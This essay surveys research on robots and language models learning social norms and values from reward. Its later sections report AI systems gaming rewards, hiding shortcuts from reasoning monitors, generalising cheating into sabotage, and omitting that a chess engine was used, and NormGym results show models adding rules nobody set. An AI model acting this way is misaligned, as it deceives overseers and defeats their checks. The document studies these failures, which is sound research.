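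The version trained on prediction earned the full point for correctly predicting that nobody would smile, look at it or shake its hand, so it could get as much reward from being ignored as from being greeted. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong predictions, the robot mostly waited, because waves and handshakes make people's behavior harder to predict. They call this hacking the reward function. They also planned to make the robot mobile so that it could approach people, but with this reward it might score highest by staying away from them.

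### A teacher with a veto

In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) argue that trial and error is generally a poor way for a robot to learn to deal with people, because a person who loses trust in it may not give it another chance. Their method, SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), lets a human teacher stop any action before the robot carries it out.

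Researchers tested SPARC in two primary schools in Plymouth with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each child, aged eight to ten, sat at a large touchscreen across from the robot and played four rounds of a game about food webs. The child had to keep ten animals alive by moving them to things they could eat. The robot had 655 possible actions, such as moving a mouse closer to some wheat as a hint, pointing something out, repeating the rules, congratulating the child or offering encouragement. A list of 210 numbers described the situation, including each animal's energy and how long ago the child had last touched something.

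The teacher was a psychology PhD student who did not know how the algorithm worked or which hypotheses the study was testing, though she later became a coauthor. She sat out of the child's view with a tablet. At first the robot had nothing to suggest, so she chose all its actions, a form of hidden remote control that researchers call "Wizard of Oz". Whenever she chose an action, she could mark what had prompted it, such as the mouse's energy, and the robot stored the action with only those details. Twice a second, the robot compared the current situation with its stored examples. If one was similar enough, the robot proposed the same action on her tablet.

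If she accepted a proposal, the robot acted and stored the case as a good example. If she cancelled it, the robot did nothing and stored it as a bad example. If she chose a different action, the robot did that instead and learned only from her choice. If she did nothing, the robot went ahead after a short delay, so SPARC treated a trainer's silence as permission. Silence had no effect under COACH, the algorithm that trained the TurtleBot.

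In the logged session with the 23rd child, for example, the robot proposed encouraging the child about 15 seconds into a round, and the teacher accepted. Later, the robot proposed congratulating the child, who was trying unsuccessfully to feed an apple to a grasshopper. The teacher instead had the robot move the mouse toward the wheat. The child tried a butterfly first and then fed the wheat to the mouse.

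### The tutor on its own

The study included 75 children, 25 in each of three groups. The first group worked with a passive robot that only gave instructions. The second worked with the robot while the teacher trained it, which took a little over three hours in total. The third worked with the trained robot acting alone, with a program that accepted all of its proposals after a short delay.

The autonomous robot matched the teacher's timing well. Senft and colleagues compared how long after a feeding the robot and the teacher used each of five kinds of action, including encouragement and congratulations, and found evidence of no difference for any of them. But the robot differed from the teacher in how often it used four of the five, and the result for the fifth was unclear. The researchers think this difference arose because the algorithm relied on some stored examples much more often than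 others.

Children with either active robot discovered more correct pairings of animals and food than those with the passive one. The supervised robot also helped children keep the animals alive longer, but the evidence that the autonomous robot did so was weaker. Senft's doctoral thesis, *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* (2018), reports a 10 to 30 percent improvement in the game.

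However, the children did not learn more from the robots that helped them. On tests before and after the game, children with the passive robot, which gave no help, gained 12 percent of the knowledge they had been missing, compared with 11 percent for those with the supervised robot and 14 percent for those with the autonomous robot. There was no meaningful difference between the groups. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a robot acting at random might have done as well as the autonomous one in the game, since they did not test one.

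The teacher's work did not decrease either, as she accepted and rejected about as many proposals at the end as at the beginning. One reason, according to her diary, was that the robot made suggestions too often for her to consider each one. In the third session she wrote that she was "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions", and ten sessions later she noticed that she had been automatically skipping good ones. The algorithm recorded each cancellation as a judgment that the action was wrong, when often she had only been too busy to decide. Sophie's trainers also used feedback in ways the algorithm misread, but they had nothing else to attend to, whereas this teacher had a child to look after and sensibly put the child first.

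### Passers-by and supervisors

People who shook Pepper's hand were only greeting it, which had the advantage that they had no reason to encourage it or be kind about its progress. There were also many of them, so no single person's habits shaped the robot. But their reactions contained very little information. Someone who ignored the hand might have been busy, shy or offended, and the robot received a reward of −0.1 in each case. It also couldn't learn why some people disliked it enough to avoid it.

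The supervisor could tell Nao which action she wanted and what had prompted it. This probably explains much of why Nao learned to use some of its 655 available actions in about three hours, while Pepper took about 56 hours to learn four. She could also prevent mistakes, whereas Pepper had to make them with people who had not volunteered to teach it. *LEADOR* (2021), a method for designing social robots, recommends this kind of live teaching because experts respond to situations in ways they cannot easily put into words.

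The disadvantage is that the robot learned one person's style. If she had encouraged children too often, the robot would have treated that as correct. Learning from many passers-by might reduce the effect of one person's oddities, but only if the robot recorded what the passers-by objected to.

### Three rewards in a shopping mall

*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a robot's manners depend on which reaction counts as success. The researchers placed a 28-centimeter robot called Sota beside the floor maps in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, where it gave directions and chatted. It learned whether to speak slowly, normally or fast, and whether to be concise or detailed.

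For each of the six styles, the robot kept a range of plausible success rates, which narrowed as it gained experience. Before each conversation, it drew one rate at random from each range and used the style with the highest. This method, called Thompson sampling, favors styles that have worked but occasionally tries the others. The researchers ran it separately for three definitions of success, with about 480 conversations for each.

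| What counted as success | Style the robot used most | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor rated it 6 or 7 out of 7 | normal speed, detailed | 50% |
| The conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye | normal speed, concise | 31% |
| The visitor spoke at least twice | slow, concise | 42% |

Visitors supplied the ratings. For the other two rewards, three of the researchers watched remotely and voted on whether each conversation had succeeded. Song and colleagues conclude that the definition of success determines which style the robot learns. That is plausible, since a reward for keeping people talking does not encourage brief, clear answers.

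Their comparison data suggest that the visitors also affected the results. In another 450 conversations, mostly on holidays, the robot chose its style at random, and the researchers apparently scored each conversation in all three ways. Fast speech did best on all three measures. When the robot used fast, detailed speech, 47 percent of these conversations ended properly, compared with none of the eight in which it tried that style while learning. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference, so the holiday visitors probably behaved differently.

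The learning robot also succeeded no more often than the random one. The overall success rates were 57 and 58 percent for ratings, 36 and 37 percent for endings, and 57 and 58 percent for continued conversation. Song and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because the weekday and holiday visitors were so different. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether learning made the robot more successful. A laboratory study would usually avoid this problem by assigning similar people to each version. In a mall, the robot has to deal with these differences, because manners that suit a weekday shopper may not suit a family on a day out.

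People's spontaneous reactions are also harder to interpret in public. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes a three-week trial of a coffee-making robot with 49 participants. The participants reacted socially to the robot's errors, but they also reacted to other people, their phones and their surroundings. A robot that learned from every smile or frown would therefore sometimes learn from reactions unrelated to its own behavior.

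### Results on the six tests

Pepper fails the origin test because its designers chose its goal, either handshakes or predictable reactions, and passers-by taught it only how to achieve that goal. Nao passes because its teacher determined which actions it favored. Nao also passes the absence test, but only weakly. After its teacher stopped supervising, it still behaved much as she had taught it, but it could not tell whether she was watching. Pepper did not face the absence test because the people it greeted were always there to supply its reward.

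Both robots dealt with new people, but nobody tried them in a different kind of activity, so neither was really tested for transfer. Neither was given the test of cost or the test of others. Both fail the test of reasons, because only new feedback or examples could change what they had learned.

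## Newcomers who must work out a community's rules

Pepper spent 14 days in public learning when to offer its hand, because it started with no information about how people greet each other. A robot controlled by a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, would already have most of that information, because people have written a great deal about how to behave. Researchers have added collections such as *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), which contains 155,000 norms, each tied to a setting such as a restaurant and to the roles people have there.

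This makes it harder to tell what a robot has learned from the people around it. If Baxter had run on a language model, it would probably have left Tan's wallet alone before Tan said anything. To test whether a robot can learn from a community, researchers need a rule it could not have read.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a new staff member at a care home, who has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. Nobody writes these rules down, so new staff learn them by watching others and noticing who gets corrected, and a care robot would have to do the same.

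### Fifty silly rules

Li and colleagues built ten simulated public places, including a café, a library and a hospital, each on a grid of squares. A newcomer controlled by a language model enters a community that already follows an unstated norm. Six to ten agents are present at a time, including the newcomer, and each wears an orange, green or blue shirt that shows its social group. Simple scripts control the other agents. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.

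The researchers wrote 50 norms in four families:

| Family | Number of norms | What they restrict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | where agents may go | nobody may leave by the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | how or when they may move | agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | how they line up | the queue goes one step left, then straight back from the counter |
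| Allocation | 11 | who may use a door, seat or area | orange shirts leave on the left, green at the bottom, blue on the right |

Researchers call arbitrary norms like these "silly rules". Li and colleagues use them so that a model cannot succeed by recalling a familiar custom. The game of daxing had the same advantage in the puppet studies, since no child could have played it before. Real communities have silly rules too, such as what to wear on one's head, and people may enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent harm.

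Nothing in the simulation physically stops an agent from breaking the norm. If it does, a red cross appears next to it for one step, where everyone can see it. The newcomer also loses points:

reward = 10 × goals reached − 0.1 × steps − 5 × collisions − 20 × violations

Each errand has two goals, so one violation cancels the whole errand's reward. The researchers told the models what the rewards and penalties were and that an unstated norm might apply.

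The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step, the model receives a picture of the scene and a description of where everyone is. It then chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer may see someone else get a cross.

After 200 steps, the model can no longer revise its latest guess. It then does three new errands in the café and three in a place it has not seen. Li and colleagues arranged all six so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. An errand counts as a joint success only if the model reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

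### Working out a rule about doors

Suppose the norm forbids leaving by the bottom door. A newcomer in an orange shirt goes to its seat, leaves by the bottom door because it is nearest, and gets a red cross. It gains 10 points for leaving and loses 20 for the violation. The simulation then sends in another newcomer with the same memory, so the model can keep learning.

Several rules could explain the cross. Considering only rules about doors, two further observations are enough to find the right one:

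| What happens | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| The newcomer leaves by the bottom door and gets a cross | nobody may use the bottom door; everyone must leave on the left; everyone must leave on the right; orange must leave on the left; orange must leave on the right |
| Another orange agent leaves on the right without a cross | nobody may use the bottom door; everyone must leave on the right; orange must leave on the right |
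| Another orange agent leaves on the left without a cross | nobody may use the bottom door |

The newcomer makes only one mistake and gets the rest of its evidence from agents that did nothing wrong. In a later test, the researchers might send it to a seat next to the bottom door. If it has learned the rule, it will walk to another door, which might add 20 steps and reduce its score by two points.

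In a real episode, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to use this kind of evidence. By step 40, it had guessed that agents must not move when within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without getting a cross. Any one of these should have cast doubt on the guess, but the model kept it until one of its own moves brought a penalty at step 96.

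### How well the models did

The table shows the percentage of errands that were joint successes. The columns for the four families and the café total cover new errands in the café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
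| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best person for each norm | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 |

Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 percent of its goals in the café, so the errands were not the main difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so it could usually follow a norm it had trouble discovering. Four smaller models had almost no joint successes.

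The human figure of 88 percent reflects the best result on each norm rather than an average. Li and colleagues had fifty people try two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. If all the norms were equally hard and each person had a 41 percent chance of success, at least one of four people would succeed about 88 percent of the time. The average person may therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5. The figure does show that people could solve the tasks, which is all the researchers wanted to check.

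Anthropic and OpenAI now have stronger models than the ones in the table, so 55.3 percent should not be taken as the limit of what language models can do.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse. Li and colleagues trained separate networks on each norm for a million steps, and their joint success rates in the café were 8.0 or 12.7 percent, depending on their design. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the networks completed nearly all their errands there. With the penalties, they spent more than half of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they only waited. Pepper also mostly waited when its designers raised the penalty for wrong predictions. Because standing still reliably avoids sanctions, the researchers also required the newcomer to finish its errand.

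### Learning from other agents

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to learn from the 173 moves fits a pattern among the models. Their guesses improved most after they were sanctioned themselves, less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw agents behave correctly. Most people who did the same tasks reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

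The way the researchers set up the models' memory may explain part of this difference. The memory contained the last ten steps and up to five older steps at which the model itself had received a cross. The written description also pointed out the model's own crosses, while another agent's cross appeared only in the picture and not in the written memory. A person relying on such notes might also learn mainly from their own mistakes. But the memory does not fully explain the 173 ignored moves, because the model received everyone's position at every step and could have changed its guess at any time.

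GPT-5.6 Sol could mostly distinguish a norm from something that many people happen to do, like eating ice cream on a hot beach. Li and colleagues took eight norms that the model had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. With one of the other two, it treated the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and giving way.

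Models also often inferred rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43 percent had no basis in the norm or the instructions, and another 29 percent only restated the task. In one case, it correctly worked out that the queue bent to the left, but added that agents had to leave by a particular route and keep out of certain areas. Such additions do not necessarily cause violations, but in a care home they could lead a robot to avoid part of a room for no reason.

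Further training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm raised its accuracy at this from 53 to 80 percent, but its joint success rate stayed at zero. Training it to choose its own moves as well raised that rate to 13.7 percent, though it still hardly revised its guesses after watching other agents. Larger models might benefit more, but the researchers did not train any.

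### Noticing that there is a rule

The models in NormGym were explicitly asked to look for a norm, but someone who joins a group usually has to notice it unprompted. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested whether models do this in 38 invented group chats. The model reads a chat whose members follow an unstated rule, then writes the next message. In one example, college friends respond to bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy.

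Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that Li and colleagues did not test, followed the rule in 47.4 percent of the chats when asked only to reply. When told that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, it followed the rule in 81.6 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 36.8 to 84.2 percent. The average for all eight models rose only from 33.2 to 46.1 percent, because the hint helped some models little and lowered one model's score.

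The two best models could often work out a local rule but did not apply it unless someone suggested there might be one. The exact scores are less certain because Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the replies, including its own, and the researchers kept only chats in which an earlier Gemini model's usual style of reply would break the rule. The chats also end with the model's message, so the model gets no reaction from the group. In an earlier test, Jacniacki and Bilski's *SCENE* (2026), scripted participants sanctioned a model that broke their rule.

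People often adjust to a new community before anyone has had a chance to correct them. *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, a study of political forums on Reddit, found that newcomers' first comments nearly matched the level of toxicity in the forum they were joining. They had written differently in other forums, and the change was specific to the new one.

Some norms are hard to learn from text because they depend on timing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, had 96 people play pedestrians and drivers meeting at a simulated crossing. When language models replaced one participant in recorded encounters, most increased the risk of a collision. GPT-5.4 Mini reduced it, but was less likely than a person to go first.

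The researchers then compared successful and unsuccessful encounters between people. In the successful ones, it became clear early who would go first, one side went while the other yielded, and the side with the advantage in position or speed usually had priority. When the researchers added these principles to the models' instructions, the models coordinated better with people. But the researchers, not the models, had learned the norms by watching.

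### Knowing a norm and caring about it

Li and colleagues test an ability they call normative competence, a term from a 2026 paper by their coauthor Gillian Hadfield and others. An agent has this ability if it can detect sanctions, work out which behavior caused them, and adjust both its own conduct and how it sanctions others.

Hadfield argues that a community has a stable order when its members agree on which behavior deserves punishment and help punish it. Punishment can be as mild as criticizing someone or refusing to do business with them. This account assumes only that members pursue their own interests, so it can apply to machines as well as people. It also implies that machines should help punish bad behavior. If AI agents replaced many of a merchant's customers and never reacted to being cheated, the merchant would have less reason to be honest.

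NormGym covers only part of this ability. The newcomer can only move in four directions or wait, so it cannot object to what others do, the way the three-year-olds did when they corrected Max. The simulation issues the crosses automatically.

Hadfield and her coauthors also draw on Adam Smith, the 18th-century economist and philosopher, who thought that people judge their own behavior by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. Smith's moral person avoids doing anything that deserves blame, even if nobody would blame them for it. An agent that only predicts sanctions avoids what other people will punish, so it might behave like Smith's moral person only while others are watching.

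NormGym cannot distinguish an agent that cares about norms from one that cares only about points. An agent loses twice as many points for a violation as it earns for a goal, so one that cared only about points would still follow every norm it discovered. The researchers also told the models to comply during the tests. A joint success therefore shows that a model knew the norm well enough to follow it, but not that it cared about the norm.

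Silly rules, such as making a queue bend to the left, also protect nobody, so they give a model no purpose to learn beyond the rule itself. A model might already have learned the rules that have an obvious purpose. A local rule with an unusual purpose might avoid both problems. For example, staff in a care home might keep one side of a corridor clear because a blind resident feels her way along the wall. A robot that had learned this purpose would also move a cart that somebody else had left there.

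### Whose manners?

A household robot would need ordinary manners more often than silly rules, and a language model might supply those manners. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' judgments with those of people who had rated robots in simulated living rooms. The people scored nine actions, such as vacuuming, carrying warm food and starting a conversation, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The models scored the same actions from written descriptions of the scenes.

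The correlation between the models' scores and people's ranged from 0.15 for a small Llama model to 0.34 for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but some error is unavoidable because people disagree. If half of the raters give vacuuming a 1 and the other half a 5, a prediction of 3 is two points off for everyone, and any other single score has a larger typical error. GPT-4o's typical error was 1.28 points in scenes where people tended to agree and 1.54 where they did not.

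Doğan and colleagues improved the predictions by adding people's reasons for their ratings, sorted into categories such as safety, crowding and whether anyone was busy. With GPT-4o's scores as a starting point, the correlation rose to 0.57, compared with 0.47 for a similar network without the reasons. However, the reasons came from the same people whose ratings the system was predicting, so a robot would have to ask each person first.

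Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, used the same ratings, which came from 444 people, but predicted each person's scores separately. They borrowed a method from recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products based on what a person has liked before. In simplified form, the calculation is

predicted score = average + person's tendency + scene's tendency + match

The person's tendency is how generously they rate in general, and the scene's tendency is how favorably people rate robots in it. The match depends on the combination of person, scene and action. Suppose the average score is 3, and two people who both tend to rate 0.5 higher are rating a robot at a crowded party, which lowers scores by 0.5. If the match for serving food is −1.5 for the first person, who worries about spills, and +1 for the second, who wants the guests fed, the predicted scores are 1.5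 and 4.

Taking into account who gave each rating raised the correlation from about 0.3 to between 0.53 and 0.57 for all five types of network the researchers tried. People must therefore differ in fairly consistent ways, because this information would not have helped if they disagreed at random. Some of the improvement may come from certain people giving higher scores to everything.

Ozbey and colleagues also used 12 people's ratings of how a robot moved around others. For these ratings, the correlation was at least 0.90 without information about the individual and between 0.92 and 0.94 with it. People may agree more about how a robot should move around them than about what it should do in a living room. This could be because movement is more a matter of norms and living-room behavior more a matter of preferences, but the two sets of ratings differ in too many ways to be sure.

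### One robot, many preferences

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSocialBench*, looked more closely at what people want from a companion robot. The researchers, who work for a robot company, wrote 210 situations that might come up at home. In a Chinese-language questionnaire, 100 people each judged 40 of these situations. For each one, they marked which of the available behaviors were appropriate or inappropriate, then chose the one they would most like.

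On average, only 51.5 percent of people chose the most popular behavior, but they often accepted behaviors they had not chosen. In one situation, the robot's battery was low and it had a task to do in about 25 minutes. Eleven of 16 people most wanted it to recharge. Twelve of 17 thought it would be appropriate to keep someone company quietly, though only one person preferred this. Such disagreements are mostly about preferences, because few of these people would have objected to the other choice.

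The researchers also asked seven language models to choose the robot's behavior, giving each model 16 different personalities. The models' answers varied less than people's. When the numbers of answers were equal, people chose an average of 4.68 different behaviors per situation, and the models chose between 2.06 and 3.46. The models were also more likely to have the robot stay quietly nearby or keep someone quiet company, choosing such behaviors 17.9 to 32.6 percent of the time, compared with 15.4 percent for people.

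When Xu and colleagues took a vote among GPT-5.6 Sol's 16 personalities, the winning behavior matched a given person's first choice 41.0 percent of the time, and that person had marked it as inappropriate 11.7 percent of the time. For a behavior picked at random, the figures would be 10.3 and 37.3 percent.

A robot that treated everyone alike could reach a match rate of at most 49.1 percent, by always picking the most popular behavior, so 41.0 percent is fairly close to the limit. Most of the errors therefore come from differences between people, which a better model of the average person would not remove. A robot that relied only on a language model might have reasonable manners, but it would still have to learn each household member's preferences from that person.

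People's answers were not very stable, either. Each participant saw one situation twice, and they made the same first choice both times in only 43 of 99 cases. Xu and colleagues caution that a single repetition cannot show whether people were inattentive or had changed their minds. Still, a robot that treated one answer as a lasting preference would often be wrong.

### Results on the six tests

When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol learned a norm in NormGym, they passed the origin test, because the community determined which doors, seats or routes they avoided. But the researchers instructed them to comply, much as Baxter's designers programmed it to obey bans. Both models also passed the transfer test for norms, since they did nearly as well in new places as in the café.

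They never faced the absence test, because the penalties still applied during the tests and the researchers had told them to comply. They did not face a real test of cost either, since they always lost more by breaking a norm than they could gain. They could not take the test of others because they had no way to sanction anyone, and there was no test of reasons because the rules had no purpose. The six tests do not apply to GRACE, StARS or the models in InterSocialBench, which only predicted or chose behavior, without a robot acting on the results.

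## Can behavior learned from reward become a value?

Claude Opus 5 usually followed the norms it worked out in NormGym, but an agent that cared only about its score would do the same, so this behavior doesn't show whether the model valued the norms. The same doubt applies to the robots that learned from smiles, praise and prohibitions. Researchers disagree about whether training with reward can produce anything more than skill at earning reward, partly because they disagree about what reward does to a learner.

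### Learning only what earns reward

On the most skeptical view, a learner picks up whatever its reward measures, even if the teacher intended something else. Google published an unusually clear example in October 2026. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly. In one small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

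Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. At the start of training, the model failed to mention 11.2 percent of its shortcuts. By the end, it failed to mention 36.4 percent. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number also rose by 26 percent:

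| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, the hidden shortcuts would have quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty was probably why the model had stopped mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Similarly, a father who scolds his son each time the boy admits to taking a cookie will probably hear fewer admissions.

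Teachers can also deliberately reward behavior that is only a means to what they want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that people's rewards often mix what they want for its own sake with what they believe will help bring it about. Suppose a woman praises a robot for closing the kitchen door because this keeps a child away from the stove. If the robot treats a closed door as good in itself, it will also close the door when the child is already inside. The reward-collecting dogs made this mistake when they walked in circles for praise that was meant to get them into the house.

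Engineers can respond by improving the reward. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report in which the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That improvement is welcome but as ambiguous as a toddler's obedience, because the models may have become more honest, or their training may have penalized more of the shortcuts that testers look for.

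Even a correct reward may not be enough to teach a robot the intended value. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes work by Pin-Yu Chen's team, which argues that models can exploit hidden correlations in their training environment. If every hot drink in a robot's training kitchen came in a red cup, avoiding red cups would earn the same reward as avoiding hot drinks.

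The red cups also show the flaw in the skeptical view. A reward for leaving the cup alone is equally consistent with learning to avoid red cups, to avoid hot drinks, or to keep the child safe. Something besides the reward must determine which of these the robot learns, so it could in principle learn to keep the child safe.

### Reward as a cause of wants

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a system that learns from reward does not necessarily want reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever was going on in the learner when the reward arrived. If a robot was watching for steam and reaching for a cup when the woman pressed "good", it becomes more likely to watch for steam and reach for cups. This can happen without the robot thinking about the button, so it need not come to want the button pressed.

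Suppose the woman leaves the remote control on the table, and the robot could get more reward by pressing the button itself than by moving tea. Turner argues that a farsighted robot that cared about the tea would have a reason to leave the button alone, because it could foresee that pressing it would strengthen its tendency to press it, until it stopped moving tea. People who know that a drug is intensely pleasurable often refuse to try it for the same reason. A less farsighted robot might press the button by accident and get into the habit, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effect.

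Turner argues that training need not produce systems that want reward, even though it favors the ones that get a lot of it. Turner compares this to evolution, which favored ancestors who passed on more of their genes, yet most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible.

A more serious difficulty is that his argument was mainly about algorithms that directly strengthen the behavior that led to a reward. The TurtleBot was trained with one of these, but the program that ran the reward-collecting dogs did pursue praise. Whether reward becomes the goal therefore depends partly on the algorithm, which engineers can choose. But a robot that does not seek praise may not value anything else either. The TurtleBot went to the cylinder when nobody was luring it there, but this could have been just a habit.

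Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it by itself. He had assumed that a learner would develop other motives long before it found out what reward was. But language models have read about reward before they are trained with it, so that training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model step by step toward editing its own reward function, the model almost never did so.

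If reward shapes a learner's values, then rewarding one kind of behavior should sometimes change other behavior too. There is some evidence of this. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat at programming exercises also cooperated with malicious actors and committed sabotage in other tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models, which consistently learned to cheat but misbehaved more widely only in some of the tests.

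The result is mildly encouraging about values, because if rewarding cheating can make a model less trustworthy in general, rewarding honesty might make one more trustworthy in general. Nobody can yet reliably predict when a lesson will spread this way, so a teacher could not count on it.

### The drive for approval

Turner's account does not explain why children so often come to care about the norms of the people around them in particular. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI modeled on the brain, proposes an explanation in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function that treats pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. One part of this function, which he calls approval reward, makes us feel good when someone we are dealing with seems pleased with us, and bad when that person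 seems displeased.

The reward also responds to imagined reactions. A woman who picks up litter on an empty beach may feel proud because she imagines, perhaps without noticing, what her friends would think. Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day. He also uses it to explain patience. Someone saving for a car has to wait three months for it but can immediately feel proud of saving.

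A robot without this drive cannot be rewarded by an absent audience. Byrnes imagines a person who secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following rules. Byrnes predicts that the robot would acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", but no pride in following them. The button's reward depends on what the person sees, whereas approval reward depends partly on what the learner is thinking. Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that rewards based only on outward behavior will teach sufficiently capable systems to deceive.

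The table applies his distinction to a robot that has learned to move hot tea away from a child.

| What the robot does | Reward from a button | Reward from an approval drive |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the tea while the woman watches | positive | positive |
| Moves the tea while alone | none | positive but weaker, from imagining her reaction |
| Leaves the tea by the child while alone | none | negative, from imagining her reaction |
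| Tricks her into thinking it moved the tea | positive | mixed, because it can imagine what she would think if she knew |

Leonardo had a small part of such a drive, since copying a person's smile made its internal state positive. But it attached the resulting valence to a toy and never to its own behavior. It also needed to see a real face because it could not imagine one.

Adding the whole drive to a robot would probably produce both values and approval-seeking, as it does in people. According to Byrnes, approval reward makes people proud of following norms when nobody is watching, but it also makes them seek credit, avoid blame and pursue status. People may take pride in honesty or in wearing the right kind of jeans, depending on whom they admire. A robot with this drive might well keep moving the tea after the woman had left, and might even object when another robot put it back. But if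 everyone the robot admired began to find its caution ridiculous, the drive would push it to leave the tea where it was, regardless of whether the child got burned.

The robot would need something closer to sympathy for the child's pain to matter to it. Byrnes treats sympathy as a separate reward, which depends on how other people feel rather than on what they think of us. Sympathy and the desire for approval might work better together than either would alone, since a robot with only sympathy could ignore any norm whose purpose it didn't see.

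Approval may also be the wrong explanation of why people follow norms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival theory, in which the human mind has a dedicated system for learning norms, complying with them and punishing people who break them. This theory explains punishment more easily. Punishing a rule-breaker wins approval only if onlookers already see it as a sign of caring about the rule, so it is hard to see how a desire for approval could have started the practice. Perhaps it started when people got angry at those who harmed them, and onlookers learned what the anger meant. But if the rival theory is right, engineers who gave a robot approval reward would have copied the wrong mechanism.

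### Norms as explicit rules

Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz think the problem is how a robot stores what it learns. According to Malle and colleagues' summary of their view, typical reward-learning algorithms are too limited to learn moral norms. Arnold and his coauthors propose combining machine learning with logic by adding explicit representations of what an agent must, may or must not do.

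Malle and colleagues add that an ordinary reward function does not distinguish good intentions from good outcomes. Suppose a nursing robot skips the step of checking a patient's name and happens to give the medicine to the right person. If the robot is rewarded for correct deliveries, it would receive the same reward as if it had checked.

Norms can also depend on what happened earlier. If Blake lent the robot a cup, the robot should give it back to him, but if Alexis lent it, the robot should not give it to Blake. A reward that depends only on who ends up with the cup cannot reflect this difference. An engineer could add the loan to the robot's description of the situation, and the name check to the description of a delivery. But she would have supplied the morally important distinctions herself, leaving the robot to learn only the numbers attached to them.

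An explicit statement can greatly change a model's behavior. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that he was testing "your ability" to play chess against the best chess programs. The model had access to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, and used it in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one. Hoang then defined an assessment of the model's own ability as one in which it should rely on its own thinking. In five further attempts, the model read this definition at the start, never used Stockfish, and lost. If the definition had made no difference, such a clean split in Stockfish use would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 tries.

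Hoang suggests that the original instruction was ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the model did not say in its final answer that it had used Stockfish. The definition corrected only the behavior it covered. A model that valued honesty would also have disclosed its use of Stockfish, however it understood the instruction.

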